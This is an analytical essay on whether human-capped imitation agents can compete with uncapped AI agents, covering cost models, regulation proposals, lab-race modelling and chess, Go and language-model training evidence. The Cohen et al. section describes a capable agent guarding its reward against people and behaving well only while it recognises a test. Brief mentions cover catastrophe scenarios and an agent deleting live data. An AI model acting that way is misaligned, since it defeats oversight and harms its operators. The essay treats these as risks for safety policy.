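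A buyer can also choose a different demonstrator for each task. Few firms could employ the country's best tax lawyer, patent lawyer and contract lawyer, but a firm could buy agents that had learned from all three. Together, these agents would cover more areas of law than any one person.

But Hanson assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability, so his ems compete with people and each other and face no stronger rival. His scenario is a good argument that copies of skilled workers would displace human labour, though it doesn't address whether anyone would buy those copies if uncapped agents were also on sale.

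### An expert's day for $2.33

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent indication of how long expert-level work takes. It contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. Each has an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess, and a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI. One problem adapts a method from an earlier paper, and someone who co-wrote that paper took about a day to solve it. The researchers estimate that other experts would have needed several days.

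OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run its own programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems in a single run. The whole set cost $116.28, or $2.33 a problem. The cost per problem is about 0.3% of the cost of an expert's day, assuming a day costs $800.

GPT-6 Astra's price shows how cheap expert-level work can be, but it is an uncapped agent, and a capped one could cost more. A strict design might need far more computing, and its owner would have to pay the demonstrator for answering questions. Still, even at 50 times GPT-6 Astra's price, a capped agent would cost about $116 a problem, compared with $800 for the expert.

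The study's problems span 11 areas, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. A capped agent with a demonstrator in each area could attempt them all. But the researchers at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. An agent that imitated those experts could well have made the same errors.

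Calculation is only part of a physicist's job. Chandra and colleagues say that current agents lack a physicist's taste in problems and are poor at switching to a more tractable question when they get stuck, so experts still have to direct them. A firm that buys either kind of agent for this work will keep paying some experts.

### Services, control and reliability

Buyers may care about other things more than ability. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that they have little reason to want a general agent that pursues goals of its own. They want services such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and they judge these by their scope, quality and reliability and by the time, money and effort needed to obtain them. Many specialised systems could together supply these services and develop new ones on request, so a single self-directed agent would add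 risk but little value.

Drexler also doubts that competition will force people to hand over their most important decisions to AI systems. Speed is often critical when a system steers a vehicle or trades shares, but people making long-term plans have time to think. A system that can make an excellent decision can instead offer several excellent options and let a person choose. Law and ethics already require human oversight for some work, such as medical experiments, so a laboratory running them gains nothing from an agent that could do without it.

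This argument helps capped agents less than it seems to, because Drexler's services are limited in their tasks but not in their skill. One of his examples is machine translation, which could become far better than any human translator and remain safe. A publisher who accepts his reasoning would probably buy that system rather than one that only matches the best human translator. Capped agents would then compete with narrow superhuman services as well as general uncapped agents. They would have a better chance in jobs that are hard to divide into narrow tasks.

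Drexler thinks someone will probably build general agents despite buyers' indifference, unless others actively prevent it. In an update, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he again grants that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, "and perhaps unavoidably".

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on accidents. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that market forces will keep people in control of AI because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, outlasted Cruise, which expanded more aggressively and had a worse safety record, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety contributed to these outcomes. However, the sample is small, and losing its licence was one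 of Cruise's main setbacks, so regulators deserve some of the credit that Narayanan and Kapoor give to the market.

They also expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, because in many areas chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled humans are already near that limit. Where this is true, a cap barely reduces an agent's value to the buyer. Physics calculations now look like an exception, since Chandra and colleagues think some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at them.

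Narayanan and Kapoor favour monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs, which a firm can apply to an uncapped agent. They do not recommend capping an agent's ability. They warn that if a person has to approve every action, either the approval becomes a formality or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. A capped agent that asks for help too often would have the same problem.

In a later keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan reports that over about two years of releases from three leading companies, models' accuracy rose dramatically, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent that is right 70% of the time succeeds at the same tasks every time, a firm can give it only those tasks, but if it may fail unpredictably at any task, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan adds that some companies that rushed to automate have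 faced unexpected costs and legal liabilities, for instance after an agent deleted live data.

He says an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without a human. The pessimistic agent is an attempt to combine all three, since it learns when to hand over to its demonstrator and does so less and less often. That is the best reason to expect buyers to value it. But capping an agent's ability doesn't by itself make it reliable, since plain imitators make errors that compound. The makers of uncapped agents are also working on reliability.

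### The buyer's break-even condition

A buyer can weigh all of this in one comparison. The uncapped agent is the better purchase only if the value of its extra performance exceeds its extra price plus the extra loss to expect from accidents:

Vᵤ − V꜀ > (Pᵤ − P꜀) + (qᵤ − q꜀) · L

V is the value of an agent's work on one task, P is the price of that work, and q is the chance that the agent causes a serious accident during the task. L is what such an accident would cost the buyer. The subscripts u and c stand for uncapped and capped.

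Suppose a firm needs calculations like those in *TheoPhysEval*. A right answer is worth $1,000 to it and a wrong one nothing. An expert charges $800 a problem and is right 90% of the time, so the firm gains an average of $100 a problem. The uncapped agent has GPT-6 Astra's results, so it is right 98% of the time and costs $2.33 a problem. The capped agent is right 90% of the time, like the expert. Its computing also costs $2.33 a problem, and on every tenth problem it needs an hour of the expert's time at $100, which adds an average of $10 a problem. Apart from GPT-6 Astra's results, these figures are invented.

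The uncapped agent's work is worth $80 more per problem and costs $10 less, so it is the better purchase unless it adds more than $90 per problem in expected accident losses. Suppose it does something like destroying the firm's research data once in 10,000 problems, and the capped agent never does. The uncapped agent is then the better purchase only if such an accident costs the firm less than $900,000.

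| Cost of an accident to the firm | Expected loss per problem | Gain from uncapped agent | Gain from capped agent | Gain from expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10 | $968 | $888 | $100 |
| $900,000 | $90 | $888 | $888 | $100 |
| $5 million | $500 | $478 | $888 | $100 |

The firm should buy the uncapped agent if an accident costs $100,000 and the capped one if it costs $5 million. Even at $5 million, the uncapped agent is worth almost five times as much to the firm as the expert, so a firm that compared it only with its current staff would buy it without realizing that the capped agent was the better choice.

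The firm also has to know the accident rate, which is hard to measure when accidents are rare. An agent that causes one accident in 10,000 problems has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 problems without any. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 problems in a row without an accident, which would cost roughly $70,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price. The test would still miss accidents that happen only in situations the testers didn't create. A capped agent with a proven bound on its risk would have an advantage here, if anyone could build one for which the proof still held.

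### Who bears the loss

L includes only the losses that the buyer bears. If an accident does $5 million in damage but outsiders bear nine tenths of it, the firm counts $500,000 and buys the uncapped agent. A firm with only $800,000 in assets would do the same however bad the accident, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Catastrophes are the main reason to design capped agents, yet most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the buyer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms neglect safety when others bear the harm. They contrast transport, where investigators can usually trace a crash to a product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the products do.

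Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which buyers do bear the cost. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The model makes each agency cheaper to run, but now and then it gives customers bad legal advice, and the agency pays in fines or lost reputation. The provider decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can then add training of their own before they compete for customers. An agency's cost per unit of output is:

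c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the agency uses and n is the amount the provider uses. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, accounts for the provider's data being less relevant to the agency's work. The term b is the accident cost that more training can reduce, β measures how quickly training reduces it, and a covers all other costs.

Each agency adds data until more data would cost more than it saves by preventing accidents. If β is 1 and b quadruples, the agency doubles its total level of safety. Competition strengthens the incentive, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. When five agencies offer moderately good substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas give a level of safety about 1.5 times the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. But adding competitors also reduces each agency's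 profits, and therefore its incentive to invest. In the same example, each of the five agencies chooses a level of safety about 17% lower than it would if there were only two.

The provider also profits from safety, even though it pays for none of the accidents, because it can charge more for a safer model. But it receives only part of the benefit, so it may invest less in safety than the agencies would collectively be willing to pay for. Shifting some of the existing liability to the provider doesn't change this, because the provider raises its fees to match.

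Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and treats the firms as identical. Two further assumptions limit what the model can show about capped agents. The first is that safety spending never makes the AI less useful, whereas a cap does. The second is that no firm can use the AI to drive its competitors out of business, which is what a firm with a capped agent has to fear from a rival with an uncapped one. The model is good evidence that customers will pay for fewer everyday accidents, but not that they will accept less ability in return.

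### Rivals that are just as cheap

The main objection to this view is that any software agent has most of the advantages in Hanson's economy. A firm can copy an uncapped agent, run it all night and speed it up. An uncapped agent can also match the range of many demonstrators, as GPT-6 Astra did across 11 areas of physics. In the invented example, the capped agent is worth $788 more per problem than the expert, but that figure is irrelevant to the choice between capped and uncapped agents.

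A lower price wouldn't make the capped agent much more competitive either. If the agent were free, the firm in the example would save $2.33 a problem and give up $80 worth of right answers. Uncapped agents are also cheap at longer tasks. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of complete physics research projects, reports an average of $26.91 and 1.73 hours per run for GPT-6 Astra, and $5.33 and 1.79 hours for the cheaper related model GPT-6.1 Sol.

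A lower price matters more when the gap in performance is small, as comparisons between uncapped models show. Chandra and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 of the 50 problems at about $0.75 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra costs three times as much, but it is the better purchase whenever a right answer is worth more than about $3.60. On one family of engineering tasks in *PhysDesignBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.417 at $32.98 a task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.399 at $4.59. If the value of the work is proportional to the score, GPT-6 Astra justifies its higher price only when a perfect result is worth more than about $1,580. A capped agent could win customers on price in a case like that if its demonstrators were nearly as good as the uncapped agent and its running costs were low.

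An agent limited to its demonstrators' ability can't earn anything from a task they can't do at all. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each tried to settle 68 mathematical conjectures. GPT-6 Astra settled two and the others none. Its failed attempts cost $545 or more each, so with those included, the two successes cost roughly $18,000 apiece. Anyone who valued a result at more than that had only one model to choose from.

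The capped agent's main advantage over an uncapped rival is its lower expected loss from accidents, and that advantage can shrink. If the uncapped agent's accident rate in the example fell to one in 100,000, the break-even loss would rise from $900,000 to $9 million. The capped agent is in a much stronger position if a customer, an insurer or a regulator bars uncapped agents from a job, because it then competes only with the expert and the firm gains the full $788 a problem by using it.

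## The view that only a rule binding every developer keeps capped agents in use

Even firms that would each gain by switching to an uncapped agent might all prefer a law that barred every developer from building or selling one. Firms with capped agents would then not have to compete against uncapped ones. Four prominent proposals would bind all AI developers to a common rule. They would limit long-term planning, general ability, intelligence relative to people, and the speed at which AI improves AI. None simply forbids agents to exceed their demonstrators, so whether capped agents would be the lawful option depends on which proposal a government chose.

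### What the proposals would limit

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, one of whom has designed capped agents, ask governments to stop developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Such an agent prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to serve its goal better over a long period. If its goal is reward, it has a reason to secure the reward against people who might withhold it. Testing cannot settle whether a very capable agent would act on that reason, because an agent that recognises the test can behave well until it ends, and a test that gives the agent a real chance to take control is itself dangerous. Regulators would therefore control the resources needed to build such agents, and developers would have to report on what they hold and make.

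A pure imitator would remain legal under this rule because it does what its demonstrator would do and pursues no goal of its own. But the pessimistic agent ranks plans by their long-run reward, so it fits the rule's definition, and a capable version would need an exemption based on its safety proof. Capped agents would also still have to compete with some superhuman systems that the rule allows, such as a translation program that plans nothing beyond the next page.

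The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on dangerous technologies, objects to superhuman general AI of any design. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which could replace people and which nobody knows how to control. He wants developers to build tools that are strong in only one or two of these respects. He proposes that governments cap the computing used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations and the computing used to run it at 10²⁰ operations a second, partly through controls built into the chips. Developers of systems strong in all three would also be strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had taken care.

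An agent that copies an excellent engineer works alone, has expert ability and can turn to many kinds of problem. It could easily count as strong in all three respects, so Aguirre's rules would regulate it heavily, while an agent that copied only the engineer's database work would be regulated less. The cap on computing might also favour the wrong agent, because a strict design may have to run many hypotheses for every decision and could reach that cap before a more capable agent that is not limited to its demonstrators' ability.

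OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out a third approach in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more able. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not give the level of that first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

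The limit would be set relative to human ability, as a capped agent's is, but somewhere above it, and uncapped agents would remain lawful up to that limit. A fixed limit would still bound how much a capped agent's owner could lose. Under Jensen and colleagues' rule for winning, a law that stopped every agent at twice the capped agent's performance would keep the owner's chance of beating a single rival from falling below 33%. If the limit kept rising, that chance would still decline, but later.

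On the same day, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. The law would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Unlike OpenAI's plan, Amodei's has an enforcer, the government, which could also block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

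The wait applies only to a developer's use of its new model in its own research, so the developer could still sell that model to the capped agent's customers. The wait also wouldn't delay the next model for long. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would put off superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects the wait to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates aren't fully independent, since both rely on the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress would speed up.

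Amodei's proposed power to block models matters more for capped agents. If an agency blocked every uncapped agent above some level of ability until its maker could show it was safe, a capped agent might be the only one left for sale. That would last until an uncapped agent met the agency's standard or the agency became less strict.

### Why one lab's restraint achieves so little

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, gives a reason to expect little from a developer adopting any of these limits alone. Its model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing to devote to making AI more capable. Each also devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

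A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys everything they all have at stake. Using a powerful model and training a stronger one both add to the hazard, and safety knowledge reduces the hazard from each. One year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore reaches each stage better prepared, but spends more months exposed to the hazard.

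If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business of equal value and one also wins a prize, such as commercial leadership. The prize makes up half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it. If three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance, while a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance.

Let V be the hazard that one more month of delay would remove. A rule that sets the same research share for every lab, and aims to maximise their joint payoff, slows them all as long as V is at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A lab that decides for itself accepts the extra month only if

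V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of labs, κ measures how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the total value. The first term exceeds r because a lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together, yet it bears the whole loss from its own delay. The second term is the chance of the prize that the lab gives up to its rivals. Under a common rule the labs slow down together and nobody's odds change, so this term disappears. With r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, a month of delay is worthwhile under the common rule if it cuts the hazard by 0.25%, while a racing lab requires a cut of 8.3%, 33 times as much.

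| | Share of computing for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no advantage in the contest from speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If only one lab adopts the common rule's 0.06%, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. They finish after about 20 months instead of 18, according to the model's formula for arrival dates. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds every developer.

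Most of the shortfall arises because the labs' hazards add up. A cumulative hazard of H gives a 1 − e⁻ᴴ chance of catastrophe, so a 75% chance corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39, or 0.46 from each of three labs. If one lab removed its own 0.46, the other two would still contribute 0.92, which gives a 60% chance of catastrophe. The rivals' slight slowing accounts for the remaining three points. The cautious lab would also gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge would not last. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 does not limit speed, and in the model it leaves the race as fast as before.

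These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing on research. The 69 months is a result that depends on those inputs. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less of the difference between the two. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs race as hard as the scenario assumes. The claim that restraint works better when it binds everyone is more believable than any of these figures.

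"Only a rule" also overstates the result. In the model, labs slow to the same pace without a rule if each publishes all its capability findings immediately, because then none can get ahead. Real labs publish late and withhold some findings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also stop without a law when they see each other's progress clearly and the danger is high enough.

A slower race only delays the competition that capped agents face. The takeoff period still ends with AI that outdoes every human scientist, so the common rule gives a firm with capped agents 51 more months before it must compete with such AI. A permanent limit on ability would protect the firm more, and it would also weaken the race, since no lab could gain anything by exceeding the limit.

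### Rules that reach only the users

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how AI can become less safe when a government regulates only the firms that use it, such as banks and hospitals, and not its developers. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose system, then a specialist adapts it for one use. Each can pay to make it safer, and they share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or for both.

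In their simplest version, only safety earns revenue. In an invented example, each unit of safety in the finished product earns 2, which the two firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each firm adds 0.5, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The product's safety is then 1.0.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.8. The developer can add nothing, because the specialist must by law make up the whole amount. The developer earns more than before, the specialist earns much less, and the product is less safe than with no rule.

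| Minimum required | Safety the developer adds | Safety of the product | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 from the specialist | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 from the developer, 1.2 from the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With suitable minimums for both firms, the product is safer and both earn more than they would without a rule. Each firm would have been willing to do more if it could have relied on the other to do the same, and the law makes that reliance possible. Laufer and colleagues find the same two effects in a fuller version of the model, where firms also invest in performance. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out the race between labs.

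The specialist in this model can make up for the developer's neglect, but a firm that buys an uncapped agent can't. An agent's tie to a demonstrator comes from how the developer trained it, and penalising the agent afterwards for straying from an imitator may not restore that tie. A law requiring hospitals to use only safe agents might therefore leave them with no capped agent to buy. To keep such agents available, the rule has to apply to developers.

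### The dispute over perplexity

Any rule about ability needs a way to measure it, and OpenAI chose perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one fragment at a time. Its perplexity is the number of equally likely fragments that would leave it just as uncertain, so lower is better. Developers usually quote the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

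A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on computing, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a model can improve a great deal without using more of them. A member of the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), prefers perplexity for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

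Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A limit on loss would treat OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 alike, because both have a loss of about 0.904, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Such a limit would also push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. And because each lab tests its models on its own code, a loss of 0.8 at one lab doesn't mean the same as 0.8 at another.

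This criticism is especially serious if the aim is to protect capped agents. A model that predicts human writing imitates people, and lower perplexity means closer imitation. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrict imitation but leave developers free to train for results, which is the method that lets an agent outdo its demonstrators. A developer could build a mediocre imitator that obeys the limit, then train it far past human ability on tasks where success is easy to check.

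Kaplan acknowledges that the limits first proposed by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would rest on "loss and other measurements". They could therefore include tests of finished agents. Using the same test material would also make the labs' scores comparable. But the simplest test for a rule about capped agents may be to compare an agent's work with its demonstrators' work on the same tasks, which requires no general scale of intelligence.

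### Foreign rivals and hidden projects

A national law does not bind other countries' developers. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and would combine pacing with limits on chip exports to China. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that, by Amodei's account, American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's.

That lead is long enough to cover a four-month delay from a 60-day wait, but not the extra 51 months in Gan's scenario. No lead is long enough to cover a permanent limit. A single country would therefore find it hardest to keep the rules that would help capped agents most.

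Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese labs, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. This could extend the American lead, but Chinese labs also do their own research. Lifland accepts that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. He proposes that the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American labs would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race.

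A country could also forbid its own firms to use uncapped agents, wherever the agents came from. Two rival law firms in the same city would then both have capped agents, so neither would be at a disadvantage. But exporters and armies would still face foreign rivals with better agents.

Even a worldwide rule could fail if developers broke it in secret. A lab that secretly speeds up while every other lab obeys improves its odds of winning the prize, so a common rule doesn't remove the temptation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* addresses this problem with a plan to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as the company's own risk assessors have. They would track how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing. The common rule in Gan's model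 would limit the last of these.

Such evaluators could also check whether an agent is really capped. Unlike customers, who see only the finished product, evaluators inside the company can read the training code and find out whether the developer rewarded the agent for results. They can do this only at companies that admit them. Unregistered projects elsewhere would have to be found by other means, such as tracking large purchases of chips.

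## How far trained imitators exceed or fall short of their demonstrators

Whether capped agents need a protective rule depends on how much better uncapped agents perform. Nobody can measure that gap directly, because strictly capped agents exist only in small simulations. But researchers have compared ordinary imitators with the people they copy, and with similar systems trained to achieve results.

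### Chess players who blunder in different positions

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained separate networks only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received the moves and results, but no ratings, rules or view of the board. To rate the networks, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

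The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. With a 500-point lead, the first network would have beaten the best players it learned from in more than nine games in ten. The second, with a 200-point lead, would have beaten the best of its own in about three games in four.

This happened only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choice. At a temperature of 1, a network plays each move about as often as the humans would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move, and the networks did best at 0.001. Zhang and colleagues prove that at 1 even a perfect imitator cannot beat its best demonstrator, assuming that all the demonstrators contribute equally in every position. It chooses each move as often as they do on average, so its score is also their average.

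In an invented example, three players each blunder in a different position:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | blunder | right | right | 2 of 3 |
| Ben | right | blunder | right | 2 of 3 |
| Carla | right | right | blunder | 2 of 3 |
| Majority | right | right | right | 3 of 3 |

At a temperature of 1, an imitator trained on all three players plays the right move two-thirds of the time, no better than Ann. Lowering the temperature to τ raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 0.5, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, and the imitator is right 80% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the odds are 1,024 to 1. If all three players blundered in position 1, a low temperature would make the imitator blunder there almost every time.

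The network with a limit of 1500 failed to beat its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to stronger players varying less in their moves, which leaves fewer individual errors for a majority vote to remove. In common positions, the games with the 1500 limit did show the least variety. This is discouraging for a firm that wants to copy only its best engineers, who may share the same blind spots. The researchers also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

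Pooling may help with judgement too. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, trained language models on journals' decisions about which papers to publish. These models judged management research pitches better than both human experts and eleven leading AI models, which barely did better than chance. A journal's decisions combine the views of many editors and referees, which may be why copying them worked so well.

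### Go without human games

AlphaGo, which started from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only from self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero overtook the earlier program after 36 hours of training and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours.

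DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves. This imitator predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that no human had known.

Starting from human games did not permanently limit AlphaGo to human ability. AlphaGo Master used human data and the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online before losing to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. Much of the programs' strength came from searching possible continuations. With search, the final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, but its network alone was rated only 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

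Go is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because every game has a clear winner and practice games harm no one. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million of them in three days, and few firms can practise their work that way.

### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

A base language model, trained only to predict text, is an imitator in a loose sense. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one further by rewarding correct answers in a fixed format, without giving it worked solutions to copy. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. DeepSeek also trained a version on thousands of worked examples in a conversational style, then used reinforcement learning to raise its accuracy from 59.0% to 74.0%.

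Zhang, Lu and colleagues' *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) made a similar comparison with a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with the best supervised training (training on demonstrations) in very small models that reason through images.

| Model and test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, base model, AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% |
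| DeepSeek, after worked examples, AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, easier mathematics (MATH-500) | 71.1% | 84.4% |
| Small image model, word problems | 39.0% | 84.6% |
| Small image model, computing then painting | 61.0% | 73.2% |

A low temperature helped greatly in chess, but a related method recovered little of the gain from reinforcement learning in mathematics. Zhang, Lu and colleagues shifted the base model's output towards whole answers that already had a high probability. Its score on the easier mathematics test rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, less than a fifth of that gain, and its score on the AIME did not improve consistently.

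The base model and the trained model differed in only a few word choices. The researchers let the base model write an answer but substituted the trained model's first choice of word, or fragment of a word, wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain on the AIME. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain with no other changes.

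An imitator can also narrow the gap by trying each problem repeatedly. The base model solved 30% of the AIME problems at least once in 16 tries, while the trained model solved 19.3% in a single try and 40% in 16. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that reinforcement learning often raises accuracy on a single try without enlarging the set of problems a model can solve in many tries. A firm that can check answers cheaply could therefore get more from an imitator by paying for extra attempts.

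Two other comparisons of reinforcement learning and imitation point in opposite directions. In *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which concerns inferring the best explanation for some evidence, both methods used the same training problems, and reinforcement learning beat imitation on every new task for one model and on 9 of 11 for another. But *DeReason* (2026) finds that imitation does better on general science questions as the training data grows, even when the answers it copies are of only moderate quality. Rewarding right answers is a slow way to teach a model facts it doesn't know.

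The demonstrations in both comparisons came from AI models, and no experiment tested an imitator of the best human experts. These experiments are good evidence that training for results adds ability when answers are easy to check, but they don't measure how far an excellent capped agent would lag behind.

### How small errors compound

An imitator can also fall below its demonstrators, especially on long tasks, because one mistake leads to others. Suppose that at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making its first mistake, and that it gets every later step wrong. It then gets an average of 0.055 steps wrong on a 10-step task and 4.9 on a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long has about 90 times as many errors. If the imitator could recover from each mistake immediately, the longer task would have only ten times as many.

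People's worked solutions often don't show how to recover from mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that they tend to leave out the checking and rethinking that led to the answer. DeepSeek's model learned to check and rethink through reinforcement learning, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often as it went back over its steps. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes other remedies for accumulating errors, such as having a model check its own steps or compare several lines of reasoning. Taking the most common of several answers raised the DeepSeek model's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

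Imitators also copy bad habits. The image models in *Pixel is All You Need* learned needless detours from their demonstrations, and reinforcement learning later removed those detours. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites experiments in which faulty reasoning in the demonstrations made imitators worse, but faulty formatting did not. Imitators are also weaker on unfamiliar work. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) cites a medical study in which reinforcement learning beat imitation by 8 percentage points on questions unlike those in training.

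The pessimistic agent's performance floor rules out a lasting shortfall of this kind. But until someone builds a usable version of that agent, a firm that buys an imitator may find it less capable than the firm's best engineer on long projects.

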